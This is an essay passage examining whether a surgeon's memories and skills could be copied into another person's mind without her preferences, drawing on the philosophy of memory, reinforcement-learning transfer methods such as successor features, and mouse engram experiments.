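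But Bernecker (2010), in *Précis of memory*, does not think that every memory can be transferred to another mind. He holds that what a person remembers must be true, and memories that refer to the person who has them would become false in someone else's mind. He calls memories of one's own mental states introversive and all other memories of facts extroversive. Extroversive memories may be in the first person or the third.

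| What the surgeon remembers about the operation | Kind of memory | Would it be true of the doctor? |
|---|---|---|
| "I was frightened" | Introversive | No |
| "I tied off the artery" | Extroversive, first person | No |
| "The artery ran behind the vein" | Extroversive, third person | Yes |

According to *Further thoughts on memory* (Bernecker, 2011), only the third kind can pass between people, even in a thought experiment where one person splits into two. This limits what counts as a memory, not what a machine could copy. The doctor might well receive "I was frightened" and have to remind himself that it was about her.

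The classification does not sort memories by how much they depend on the donor's preferences. "The operation was timid" does not refer to the surgeon, but it may depend on her contempt for timidity. "I wanted the professor to be impressed" is about one of her desires, but a person can remember a desire without having it, as an adult can remember wanting to drive trains at the age of six without wanting to drive them now.

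Schechtman (2011), in *Memory and identity*, concedes that some memories do not presuppose personal identity and, according to Bernecker, accepts that these could be transferred as quasi-memories. But she denies that they include memories of one's own experiences, which are the memories that theories of identity rely on. On both views, then, the doctor could receive the memory of the artery's position, but the views differ on whether he could receive the memory of the afternoon itself.

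Bernecker also argues that amnesia makes holism implausible. If a memory's content depends on the rest of a person's psychology, it should change when much of that psychology disappears. After his operation, Henry Molaison did not know where he was living or whether his parents were alive. But Klein and Nichols describe how he still enjoyed telling people about shooting a rifle with a scope behind his childhood home in Connecticut. A moderate holist could reply that he had lost too little to affect that memory. He was also always enthusiastic when he got to the scope, so his pleasure in the memory had survived along with it.

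Klein and Nichols also mention a patient, D.B., who after a cardiac arrest could not recall a single event from his life but still knew what sort of person he was. This suggests that brains store a summary of a person's character separately from memories of events, so a machine might copy those memories without the summary. However, knowing that one is ambitious is not the same as being ambitious, and the case does not show where D.B.'s preferences were stored.

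### Patient R.B.

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought it impossible to remember an event without being convinced that one existed at the time. Klein and Nichols consider a psychological version of this claim, that the brain cannot produce a memory of an event without representing it as one's own. They compare this to the way people see a hollow mask as a face that bulges outwards, because the system that recognises faces cannot represent a hollow one. If this claim were true, any copied memory would present the surgeon's past as the doctor's own.

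Klein and Nichols think that one patient disproves the idea that remembering an experience always includes a sense that it was your own. R.B. was a 43-year-old engineer when a car hit him on his bicycle in 2002 and injured his head. He lost his memory of a few days around the accident. He could recall earlier events at will, including when and where they had happened, and other people confirmed those that could be checked. But he said that he did not "own" these memories. Picturing himself as a child with his family on a beach in New London was like looking at a photo of someone else's vacation. He could picture the lounge at MIT where he had studied with friends, but it felt like something his parents might have described from their own college days. He did own the fact that he had a degree from MIT, as well as everything he remembered from after the accident. Over about eight months, he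 regained ownership of the older memories one at a time, in no order that he could discern.

Klein and Nichols conclude that one part of the memory system supplies the content of a memory and another supplies the sense that the memory is one's own. They offer R.B.'s memories as an answer to Schechtman. The memories were accurate, so they were not delusions. They also did not presuppose that R.B. was the child on the beach, because he regarded that child much as he might regard another person.

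Roache thinks they have misread R.B., who said that recalling the lounge had "the feeling of imagining". This suggests to her that his memories did not feel like memories at all. If so, he did not have ordinary memories that lacked only a sense of ownership. She compares them with cases where people mistake an old memory for a new idea, as George Harrison did when he unknowingly reused the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". She also argues that this could not happen to everyone all the time, because memory gives people direct knowledge of their past. If memories never felt like memories, people would have to work out which of their mental images to trust.

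Klein (2016), in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, answers Roache with more quotations from R.B. He said that he watched his memories like "a movie about me that I didn't make", and that the ones from after the accident felt like things he had lived through. Klein adds that on Roache's account a lifetime of imaginings would have had to turn into memories within months, which would be unique in neurology. This seems to miss her point, because she says only that remembering his past felt like imagining to R.B., not that he was imagining it. But the new quotations do support Klein on what R.B. felt was missing. R.B. repeatedly says that the scenes do not feel like his, and compares them to imaginings much less often.

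The doctor could benefit whichever of them is right, because R.B. recalled scenes in detail without feeling that they had happened to him. His case cannot show how a memory would fare in a different mind, because his memories were still in the brain that had formed them, surrounded by his knowledge of his family, his friends and his own character. If Schechtman is right that a memory's content depends on this background, R.B. had most of what he needed to keep that content, while the doctor would have his own background instead.

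R.B. may also be a poor guide to how the surgeon's memories would feel to the doctor. Klein now thinks that a memory acquires its sense of ownership when it is recalled. The doctor's undamaged brain might therefore supply that sense when he recalled the surgeon's operation. He would then feel that he had stood in her operating theatre and would know only by inference that he had not, the reverse of R.B.'s experience.

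### Memories that share synapses

Even if a memory would make sense in another mind, someone has to extract it from the first. Schechtman makes this point in what she calls the engineering version of her argument. Bernecker cautiously favours a model in which many memory traces share the same synapses. Schechtman replies that, if so, transplanting a small number of traces does not seem possible.

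A store with only two connections shows why it is hard to copy one memory without another. A cue consists of two numbers. The store multiplies each number by the strength of one connection and adds the results, and it holds a memory if that memory's cue produces a total of 1. Suppose the cue for the failed graft is (1, 1) and the cue for the applause at a prize ceremony is (1, −1). Strengths of ½ and ½ would store the graft alone, and strengths of ½ and −½ would store the applause alone. To store both, the surgeon's brain adds the two pairs of strengths and gets 1 and 0. The first connection now produces the entire response to both cues, so copying it would give the doctor both memories, while copying the second would give him neither.

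But an engineer who knew the right cue could avoid this by presenting (1, 1) to the surgeon's store, observing the response, and then setting the doctor's connections to ½ and ½. The doctor's store would now respond to the graft with 1 and to the applause with 0. So although the engineer can't cut out a memory that shares its connections with others, they can rebuild it elsewhere. But rebuilding has side effects. Before the transfer, the doctor's empty store responded to the cue (1, 0) with 0, and now it responds with ½. That cue is halfway between the cues for the graft and the applause, so part of the response to the graft has spread to a cue that only resembles it. A real brain has far more connections, which leaves more room to keep memories separate, but it also has a lifetime of other memories that a new one could disturb.

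An exocortex that learned the way Sotala and Valpola expect would face the same problem, because a part of the device might not correspond to any particular memory.

Bernecker claims that people could transfer some memories in principle, and a practical difficulty does not refute that. The difficulty matters more to the doctor, who wants an operation that works. His prospects would improve if traces were more distinct than the model implies. Andonovski argues in *Engrams as Mental Files* that they are discrete structures, each probably with a stable index in the hippocampus and a representation of the event spread across the cortex. A machine might use the index to find everything that belongs to one memory. Copying the index alone would not work, because in the doctor's brain it would point to whatever his own cortex contained, like a page number applied to a different book. The underlying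 biology is also unsettled. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie say in *What are memories made of?* that it is unclear how far neuroscientists agree that groups of synapses store memories.

A philosopher might still ask whether a rebuilt memory is a quasi-memory. Bernecker distinguishes retaining something from relearning it, and the doctor's brain would arguably have learned about the graft from a machine, much as Sacks learned about the bomb from a letter. But if the memory is accurate and useful in an operation, the doctor has little reason to care whether it counts as a quasi-memory.

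### What the donor cared about

Some of the surgeon's memories would make sense to someone who didn't care about the things she cares about. For example, the fact that an artery runs behind a vein doesn't depend on her desire to be admired. But her ambition may have affected which arteries she remembers. If she paid most attention to rare operations that impressed her colleagues, the doctor would receive a lot of knowledge about those and much less about the hernias he sees every month. His knowledge would be lopsided, but his core preferences wouldn't change.

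The surgeon's memory of the failing graft does depend on a preference, because the four minutes make little sense to someone who does not care whether the patient lives. But the doctor already cares, so the machine would not have to copy that preference from the surgeon. The more the doctor and the surgeon have in common, the less of the surgeon's mind the machine would have to copy along with the memory.

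The hardest cases are memories that depend on a preference the doctor lacks. Suppose the surgeon remembers the evening when a rival won a prize she had wanted for years. If the doctor received only the scene, he would remember a stranger's name, some clapping and perhaps a sinking feeling he couldn't explain. To understand the memory, he would need to know that she had wanted the prize, but he could know this without wanting it himself, just as he could know of her contempt for timidity without sharing it. So even where holism is right, copying a memory may only require copying information about the donor's preferences.

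As Schechtman could point out, knowing about a disappointment is not the same as remembering it the way the surgeon does. The doctor would lose that part of the memory, but he could probably do without it. R.B. knew that he had once been able to walk, but he had "no sense of loss", because it had not been "me" who could. He felt that he was learning an interesting new skill. This is one remark by one patient, and nobody measured his feelings about the rest of his past, but it suggests that a person can have an accurate memory without the feelings that usually go with it.

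If the sinking feeling did transfer, it would not immediately make the doctor ambitious. On Schechtman's account, a mental state belongs to a person partly because they can see it as an intelligible part of their life. A pang at a stranger's success would not fit into the doctor's life, and he might dismiss it as the surgeon's. The danger is that he would instead explain it by deciding that he had always wanted recognition, which would make the feeling fit.

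The doctor would most need her memory of the patient she lost near a blood vessel, which left her dreading both another death and her colleagues' opinion of her. He would welcome the first dread but not the second. If her brain stores them separately, a machine could in principle copy one without the other. If it stores a single dread with both causes, he would have to take all of it, or take none and rely on his own fear of losing a patient.

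## Copying a skill that was learned for someone else's goals

Unlike the memory of a bad afternoon, the surgeon's skill came from thirty years of practice, and her wish to be admired influenced what she practised and when she was satisfied. The doctor wants to use her skill on his neighbours. Whether he can depends on what a skill consists of and how her brain stores it.

### Facts, abilities and noticing

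The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He thought no list of truths could turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one. He also argued that if acting intelligently always required considering some truth first, there would be a regress. People can consider a truth intelligently or stupidly, so considering it intelligently would require considering another truth first, and they could never begin. Critics reply that people constantly use what they know without considering it, as when someone turns a doorknob to leave a room.

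Philosophers called intellectualists hold that know-how is knowledge of facts. On a simple version of their view, a surgeon knows how to repair a valve if she knows that a particular way of repairing it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a difficult case for them. Mary, a good swimmer, forgets how she swims, although her body is as able as before. She watches a recording of herself swimming the previous day and learns that the way it shows is a way she can swim, but she would still drown if someone threw her into a pool. Many intellectualists answer that Mary knows the right fact but does not represent it in a practical way. Carlotta Pavese compares a practical representation to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the system can already carry out.

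If Pavese is right, a copy of the surgeon's program would consist of steps that suit her hands, and it would be no use to the doctor if his fingers could not perform every step. But neither side in this debate makes her ambition part of her know-how. Intellectualists count know-how as a kind of knowledge, and Ryle's followers usually count it as a kind of ability.

In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) describe a skill as a disposition to acquire, while acting, the knowledge that guides the action. A cricket ball can reach a batsman at 160 kilometres per hour, and advanced players judge where it will go partly by watching the bowler's arm before the ball is released. Similarly, an expert surgeon can adjust her scalpel to a surprising complication when a novice who has read the same journals cannot. On this account, the doctor needs whatever makes the surgeon notice such complications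 in time.

Preferences might still be copied along with a skill if the skill includes knowing what one ought to do. Stanley and Williamson point out that knowing when to raise a mitt can mean knowing when one ought to raise it. This is harmless in baseball, where every fielder wants to catch the ball. But a surgeon also has to know whether to operate, and the answer may depend on how she weighs a longer life against months of pain. If the doctor who receives her skill weighs them differently, her disposition would give him confident answers that are wrong by his own standards.

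### Whether skill includes caring

A person can display a skill by failing on purpose. As Stanley and Williamson observe, only a very good player can lose deliberately without appearing to. Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, discusses more cases in which a person's skill doesn't depend on their motivation. A tennis expert who makes a half-hearted effort today is still an expert. A surgeon who operates to get rich may operate as well as one who wants to heal people. Virtues are different, because a person who chooses to be cruel is less kind for having done so. The examples of skill are encouraging for selective transfer because they suggest that a recipient could have the surgeon's skill without the surgeon's reasons for using it.

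Stichter adds that people judge performers as well as performances. A surgeon who recommends needless operations for the fee may carry them out expertly and still be a bad surgeon. In *Aristotle and Expertise*, Birondo treats caring as part of expertise. If a surgeon makes only half-hearted attempts at routine life-saving operations, and explains that she could do them if she really wanted to, Birondo thinks she has only an "anemic" skill. He compares her to a man who insists that he could be faithful to his wife if he really wanted to.

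The doctor can accept either view. If he receives the anemic skill, he could supply the missing caring himself, since he already wants his patients to do well.

Birondo's other argument is more troublesome. Medicine aims at health, but someone has to decide what pursuing health means in a particular case, such as when a competent patient with incurable suffering asks to come off life support. If the surgeon's expertise includes a way of settling such questions, the doctor may receive her values along with it. Stichter holds that a skill's goal is essentially fixed, as winning is in chess, and that judging the worth of a goal takes practical wisdom, which is not part of the skill. If so, an engineer could copy the skill and leave those judgments out. Chess fits this description better than medicine does, because two good doctors can disagree about when to stop treatment.

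Caring also matters for acquiring and keeping a skill. Stichter reports estimates that expertise takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours of practice aimed at things the learner cannot yet do. Research on ageing experts suggests that keeping a skill takes as much effort as acquiring it. A transfer would spare the doctor the 10,000 hours but not the upkeep, so the skill may fade if he prefers to be home for dinner. Ryle would have called this a loss of equipment. *An Inculcated Caring* (2022) quotes him as saying that someone whose Latin has become rusty merely has less equipment, whereas someone who becomes less conscientious is "a somewhat changed person", and the doctor wants the skill without that kind of change.

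The ability to notice what matters seems to be part of a skill rather than part of the goals it serves. Stichter follows Rosalind Hursthouse, who argues that good and wicked people can share this ability. A generous person and a psychopath may be equally quick to see what someone needs, though only the generous person will help. So a kind doctor who copied a surgeon's skill could use her ability to spot a failing graft. But she developed that ability for her own purposes, and she may be quick to notice anything that would embarrass her in front of colleagues and slow to notice that a patient is frightened. If she never learned to notice fear, the doctor's kindness would not make him notice it.

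### Habits that outlast their purpose

Some of what the surgeon does no longer depends on her purposes. Ryle contrasted skill with habit because a skilled person watches for mistakes and corrects them. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, replies that Ryle confuses two senses of acting automatically. A surgeon acts automatically when she ties a perfect knot without attending to it, and also when she absent-mindedly ties a knot where she needed a clip. In the first case she is displaying her skill, so habit and skill are not opposites.

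Psychologists can test for habit without judging how attentive anyone seems. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test around 1980. They trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. When they gave the rats the lever again, they supplied no food, so a rat could not discover during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. It would press less only if it combined its knowledge that the lever brought food with its new dislike of the food. Rats with moderate training did press less, but Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

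The change can happen quickly. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes an experiment on thirteen rats, six working for a sugar solution and seven for grain pellets. Each trial began when the lever slid into the chamber. To devalue a reward, the researchers let the rats fill up on it before the test. For comparison, they filled the rats up on a different food. After one training session, the rats pressed less when they were full of the food they had earned by pressing. After six sessions, which food they had filled up on no longer detectably affected their pressing. With so few animals, the experiment could have missed a weak remaining sensitivity.

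But long practice does not always produce a habit. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* pressed a lever for alcohol less if they had just had some, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. Some rats became more sensitive to the value of the alcohol as training went on. The surgeon's thirty years of practice therefore don't prove that her technique has become a habit.

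*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* is more directly relevant to the doctor. The researchers gave rats a drug that made them associate their food with nausea. The rats pressed the lever as often as before but went less often to the tray where the food used to arrive. Apparently they no longer wanted the food but kept the habit of working for it. This supports the earlier point that habits, one of the three places where Sotala locates preferences, can outlast the desires that produced them.

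If the doctor received the surgeon's habit of choosing the hardest repair, he might unlearn it. When the researchers let the lever produce the nauseating food again, rats given only salt water before the sessions pressed it less, but rats given a drug that blocks one kind of dopamine receptor did not. But the doctor would also have to learn from bad results, and patients could be harmed while he did.

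### What an agent stores

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science about how agents learn from reward, lets researchers identify exactly which parts of a skill contain preferences. An agent might store a model of the world, which predicts the result of each action, or a reward function, which gives the value of each result. Or it might store an action value for each action in each situation, a single number that adds up all the reward the agent can expect from then on. Researchers call action values cached when an agent looks them up without recalculating them.

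*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models the lever experiment in these terms. A rat that presses the lever and then goes to the food tray gets a reward of 1, and nothing for doing only one of these. After the food is paired with poison, the reward becomes −1. In a simplified version with a single round, where a reward one step later counts for nine-tenths as much, pressing the lever is initially worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A rat with a model and a reward function can recalculate after the poisoning, find that pressing is now worth 0.9 × −1 = −0.9, and stop. A rat that has only the cached 0.9 keeps pressing until experience changes that value.

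The same thing would happen in a transfer between two rats. Suppose the recipient has always hated the food. If it receives the donor's model of the world, it can combine that with its own reward of −1 and leave the lever alone, but if it receives the donor's cached value instead, it will press the lever.

An engineer cannot remove the donor's preference from the cached number alone, because many combinations of fact and preference produce the same number. A value of 0.9 could mean that pressing always brings food worth 1, or that it brings food worth 2 half the time. An engineer who knew the rules of the experiment could work backwards. Going to the tray after a press is worth 1, and nine-tenths of that is the full 0.9, so the press itself must bring no reward. But that engineer could give the recipient the rules directly and would not need the cached values.

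Copying only the surgeon's model of the world would avoid copying her preferences, but a model is slow to use because the agent has to work through what might follow from each action. When a graft gives way and she has four minutes, the surgeon relies on answers she has already worked out. Those answers mix facts with preferences. If a machine left them out, the doctor who received the copy might understand the operation perfectly but take too long to finish it.

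### Separating consequences from preferences

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents a way for an agent to store worked-out answers separately from its preferences. The method describes each result by a list of features, such as how much money and safety it brings. An agent's preferences are a list of weights, one for each feature, and the reward for a result is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

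The agent then adds up the features that it expects from following a policy, counting later ones for less. These totals are the policy's successor features. Multiplying them by the weights gives the action value:

*value = successor features × weights*

The equation holds because weighting the features at each step and then adding the results gives the same value as adding the features first and then weighting the totals. Adding first keeps the preferences (the weights) out until the last step, so someone else can take the totals and multiply them by different weights.

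Suppose a courier can take one of two routes. Route A scores 10 for money and 2 for safety, and route B scores 6 for money and 9 for safety. The donor wants only money, so its weights are 1 for money and 0 for safety. Route A is worth 10 to it and route B is worth 6. It has learned route A and knows nothing about route B. The recipient wants only safety, so route A is worth 2 to it and route B is worth 9. How well the recipient does depends on what it copies from the donor.

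| What the recipient copies | Value it gives route A | Value it gives route B | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor's cached value | 10 | Unknown | 2 |
| Successor features of route A | 2 | Unknown | 2 |
| A map with both routes' features | 2 | 9 | 9 |

The recipient takes a dangerous road whether it receives the cached value or the successor features. With the cached value, it rates the road a 10, but with the successor features it knows that the road is bad, which gives it a reason to look for another. The successor features don't transfer the donor's greed into the recipient's preferences, but the recipient is still 7 worse off than it could have been, because that greed determined what the donor learned.

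A recipient whose preferences differ somewhat from the donor's can sometimes use the donor's skill without losing anything. If the recipient gives safety a weight of *x* and money a weight of 1 − *x*, route A is worth 10 − 8*x* and route B is worth 6 + 3*x*, so route A is better whenever *x* is less than 4/11. When the weights are equal, route A is worth 6 and route B 7.5, so the recipient loses 1.5 by taking route A.

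There is a limit to how much a recipient can lose, and the two routes show why. The recipient's loss from taking route A instead of route B has three parts:

- The recipient values route B 3 more than the donor does (9 instead of 6).
- The donor values route B 4 less than route A (6 instead of 10).
- The donor values route A 8 more than the recipient does (10 instead of 2).

Adding these gives 3 − 4 + 8 = 7. The middle term can never be positive, because the donor would then have chosen route B. So the loss can never exceed the sum of the two disagreements between donor and recipient, here 11. If they want nearly the same things, both disagreements are small, so the loss is small too.

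Barreto and colleagues prove a general version:

*loss ≤ 2(Fd + e) / (1 − γ)*

Here *d* is the distance between the recipient's weights and those of the most similar donor, *F* is the largest size a result's list of features can have, and *e* allows for errors in the stored values. The formula includes a 2 because there are two disagreements, each no larger than *F* times *d*. The discount factor *γ* is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay (nine-tenths in the lever example), and dividing by 1 − *γ* allows for disagreements that continue at every later step. For the couriers, who make one choice and store exact values, *γ* and *e* are zero, *F* is about 10.8 and *d* is about 1.4, so the limit is about 31, while the real loss was 7. If the recipient gives money and safety equal weight, the limit falls to about 15 and the real loss to 1.5. The formula guarantees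 that similar preferences keep the loss small, but it overestimates a particular recipient's loss.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) uses the largest difference between any two reward functions instead of the distance between weights. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the analysis to agents that differ in their surroundings as well as their rewards. The doctor would need this extension because the same incision may lead to a different result in a village without a blood bank.

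A recipient can do better by copying skills from several donors than from one. Barreto and colleagues let an agent store the successor features of many policies and, at each step, take the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. They prove that if the stored values are exact, the agent does at least as well as it would by following any single policy. It can do better than all of them when different policies are best at different points. If a second courier had learned route B, a recipient with both skills could choose the best route whatever weights it gave to money and safety. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) develops the idea of using a set of policies as a basis for transfer to new preferences.

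Barreto and colleagues tested their method on an agent that moved through four rooms, collecting some objects and avoiding others. The agent faced 250 tasks in turn, each lasting 20,000 steps and each with different rewards for the three classes of object. Agents with successor features earned more than twice as much on average as agents that reused old policies in another way, which earned about twice as much as agents that used a standard learning method. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four targets also got better at reaching eight others for which it had no specialised policy.

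These agents had to adapt to new rewards, much like an animal that has eaten and is now thirsty. The doctor is worse off in one respect, because successor features help only if their list includes what the recipient cares about. The couriers' list included safety, even though the donor gave it no weight. If the surgeon's brain never kept track of how far her patients had to travel for their check-ups, the doctor could not work out which operation would spare his neighbours the journey just by changing the weights.

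### When only the behaviour is available

Successor features require access to what the donor has stored. A machine might have only the donor's policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation. It would then have to work out which parts of her behaviour come from her preferences and which from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the policy alone is not enough to tell these apart.

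"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants, and the planner turns it into behaviour, including the person's biases and errors. Suppose a surgeon chooses the hardest repair whenever senior colleagues are watching. One explanation is that she wants admiration and is good at getting it. Another is that she wants only the best for her patients, but having an audience makes her overestimate how safe the hard repair is. She might also want nothing and just behave this way. She might even hate admiration and be so bad at avoiding it that she always does the opposite of what would work. Each explanation can fit her whole policy, which is what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her in new situations would not help.

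When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation of the surgeon's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. The explanation that she wants nothing contains little else, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The explanation that she hates admiration and always fails to avoid it is hardly longer, because a programmer can get it by reversing the sign of both her wants and her planning.

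A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it has to include the strength of each of her biases. Psychologists have found, for example, that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's errors would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single digit. But in any ordinary language it is easy to reverse two signs, so simplicity doesn't favor the surgeon's actual preferences over their exact opposite.

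The same difficulty would arise in copying a skill from a language model using only its behaviour. It would be worse than with Mr Smith's bets, because there the decision theorist could at least assume that Mr Smith was choosing sensibly.

One solution is to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. A common one is that people make mistakes at random and choose worse options less often. This fails when someone makes the same mistake every time, because a machine will treat the mistake as something they want. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that work better. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that researchers can identify a small set of them. But these judgments vary between cultures, and people may judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

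The doctor might not need to know what the surgeon wanted. He could follow her policy, record what happens to the patients, and judge the results by his own preferences. An agent can learn a policy's successor features in the same way, by following the policy and adding up the features. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which concerns the donor's reward function. But the doctor would have to try the skill before he could judge it, and he would learn only what the surgeon's way of operating leads to. He would not learn about any better way that she had passed over.

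The other solution is to look inside the donor. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been betting as if he had them, and Alice calls. If she wants money, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one-half. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, her program estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one-half. Both programs make the same call here, but anyone who could read the one Alice used would know what she wanted.

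They would know it only if the parts of the program meant what their names suggest. A programmer can label a variable "chance of winning", but nobody has labelled the surgeon's neurons. A group of neurons that became active before every prestigious operation might represent the admiration she expected, but prestigious operations are also difficult, and the same neurons might make her careful.

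## What experiments on brains show

Neuroscientists can study what a group of neurons does by switching it on and observing the effect. Researchers have used this method in mice to test whether a memory can be separated from the good or bad feeling that goes with it. A few other experiments have tried to transfer learning from one animal to another.

### Giving a memory the opposite feeling

The biologist Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" more than a century ago for the physical trace of a memory. Today it usually means a particular set of cells. In *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Colón, Famuyide and Eisch (2026) count cells that were active while an animal learned something as an engram only if someone has shown that silencing them impairs the memory and that reactivating them is enough to bring it back.

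In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) tried to change an engram's valence, the good or bad value a brain attaches to a thing, place or event. They used a virus and genetically modified mice to make cells sensitive to light if they were active during a chosen period. During that period, some male mice received four electric shocks to the feet in a chamber, and others spent two hours with a female. Blue light from an optical fibre could later reactivate these cells. In some mice, the cells were in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps record the setting of an event. In others, they were in the basolateral amygdala, which is involved in both fear and reward.

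Two days later, each mouse explored a box in which the light came on whenever it entered one end. Mice from the shock group avoided that end, while mice that had met a female spent more time there. Both effects occurred whichever of the two regions contained the light-sensitive cells.

The researchers then tried to reverse these reactions. Mice from the shock group spent twelve minutes with two females while the light reactivated the cells from the shock experience. Mice from the other group received shocks while the light reactivated the cells from their time with a female. When the cells were in the dentate gyrus, mice that had avoided the light began to seek it out, and the other group began to avoid it. When the cells were in the amygdala, the original reactions stayed as strong as before. Using the light without females or shocks did not change the reactions.

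The reversal also changed how the mice behaved without the light. When mice from the shock group returned to the chamber for the first time since the shocks, those with light-sensitive cells in the dentate gyrus froze less than they had on the day of the shocks. They also sniffed more, as male mice do when they smell a female.

Redondo and colleagues traced the change to the connection between the dentate gyrus and the amygdala. Normally, switching on the dentate gyrus cells also reactivated many of the amygdala cells active during the original event. After the reversal, it reactivated fewer of them, although about as many amygdala cells responded overall. The researchers infer that the memory of the place had become linked to different amygdala cells, and that each amygdala cell can drive either fear or attraction but not both.

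This is encouraging for selective transfer. If the surgeon's brain works the same way, a machine might copy her hippocampal record of an operating theatre without the amygdala cells that make her dread it. But a memory's valence differs from a core preference. The mice presumably disliked shocks and liked females throughout. The experiment changed which of the two they associated with a place, and the method worked only because they still had those likes and dislikes. The surgeon's wish for admiration is more like the mice's liking for females, which nobody tried to remove.

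The reversal also left the mice worse informed, because shocks really had happened in that chamber and fear was at least part of how the mice registered the danger. If a machine left out the surgeon's dread of a certain blood vessel, the doctor might miss the warning too, unless the surgeon's brain also stores the danger as a fact. A mouse cannot report what it remembers, so it is hard to tell whether these mice had forgotten the shocks or remembered them without fear.

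### Cells that record what a thing is

*Representations of stimulus meaning in the hippocampus* (Biane, Ladow and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from cells in the ventral hippocampus, which earlier studies had linked to emotion. Thirsty male mice encountered two pleasant things (sugar water and the smell of a female) and two unpleasant ones (a mild tail shock and the smell of a coyote). Of the cells that responded to more than one of these, 78% responded to a mixture of pleasant and unpleasant ones. If the cells encoded whether something was pleasant or unpleasant, many should have responded to both pleasant things and neither unpleasant one, or the reverse.

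The researchers also trained a computer program to tell sugar water from shocks by the activity of all the cells together, then tested it on recordings of the two smells. If the program had picked up a general signal for good and bad, it should have told the female's smell from the coyote's, but it did no better than chance. The same method did distinguish smells from things that were not smells. The cells' activity therefore contained general information about what kind of thing the mouse had met, but apparently not about whether the mouse liked it.

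Another of their experiments is closer to what a transfer would need. Mice drank vanilla milk, which they like, then received an injection that made them ill, and afterwards they avoided the milk. If the hippocampal cells recorded valence, their response to the milk should have become more like their response to very salty water, which mice naturally dislike. Instead the two responses became easier to tell apart, and a program trained on recordings from before the illness could still identify the milk from recordings made afterwards. The cells still represented the milk in much the same way, even though the mice no longer liked it.

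One result points slightly the other way. When the mice tasted four liquids, a program could identify the liquid with 80% accuracy and tell good tastes from bad with 54% accuracy, a little better than chance. Biane and colleagues suggest that this small edge may come from mice moving their mouths differently when they drink something nasty.

In *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, Mohanta and Tye (2025) accept these findings and list regions where cells do seem to represent good and bad in general, including the basolateral amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. But they suspect that most circuits that deal with valence never represent it in this general way, and instead link a particular stimulus fairly directly to a particular response. A direct link from a bitter taste to spitting it out contains no general signal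 of value that an engineer could leave out, so the engineer would have to copy the whole link or none of it, as with a cached action value.

Other researchers have found hippocampal cells that do seem to divide by valence. In *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams*, Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues (2022) used two colours to label the cells active during two experiences in the same mouse. Cells active during time with a female lay mostly towards the back of the ventral hippocampus, and cells active during shocks lay mostly towards the front. The first group was more likely to respond when mice later drank sweetened condensed milk, and the second when the researchers restrained them. The two groups also differed in which genes were active and where they sent their signals. *Dopamine receptor 1-expressing cells in the ventral hippocampus encode cocaine-context associations*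 reports that one type of cell there becomes active at a tone that mice associate with shocks, but less active in response to surroundings they associate with reward.

The disagreement may come partly from the methods. Shpokayte and colleagues labelled cells active at some point during a long experience, whereas Biane and colleagues followed activity from moment to moment. Biane and colleagues also suggest that valence may depend on where a cell sends its signals. A cell that signals to the nucleus accumbens might handle mostly pleasant events, even if its activity only identifies the event.

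Shpokayte and colleagues' experiments with light fit this suggestion fairly well. Switching on the labelled cells did not make mice approach or avoid a place, but switching on the cells' endings in the amygdala or the nucleus accumbens could, and the reaction those endings produced could change. If this is right, a machine that copied only the activity of the surgeon's hippocampal cells might leave their valence behind, while copying their connections as well might transfer it.

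### A memory spread over several regions

The hippocampus holds memories together with other brain regions. Colón and colleagues cite evidence that even a mouse's memory of a chamber where it was shocked is spread over many regions. Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, studied how two of these regions work together.

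Researchers trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze with a visual signal at the left or right end. In one setting, the mice got water by turning towards the signal, and in the other by turning away from it. The researchers labelled hippocampal cells that were active in one setting, and later reactivated them while the mice were in the other. The mice then tended to follow the rule from the setting in which the cells were labelled. They did so whether the rule meant turning left or right, so the cells had brought back a rule rather than a movement. Within hundreds of milliseconds, activity in the prefrontal cortex also shifted towards its usual pattern for that setting. When the researchers instead reactivated cells labelled while the mice sat in the dark, the mice chose at random.

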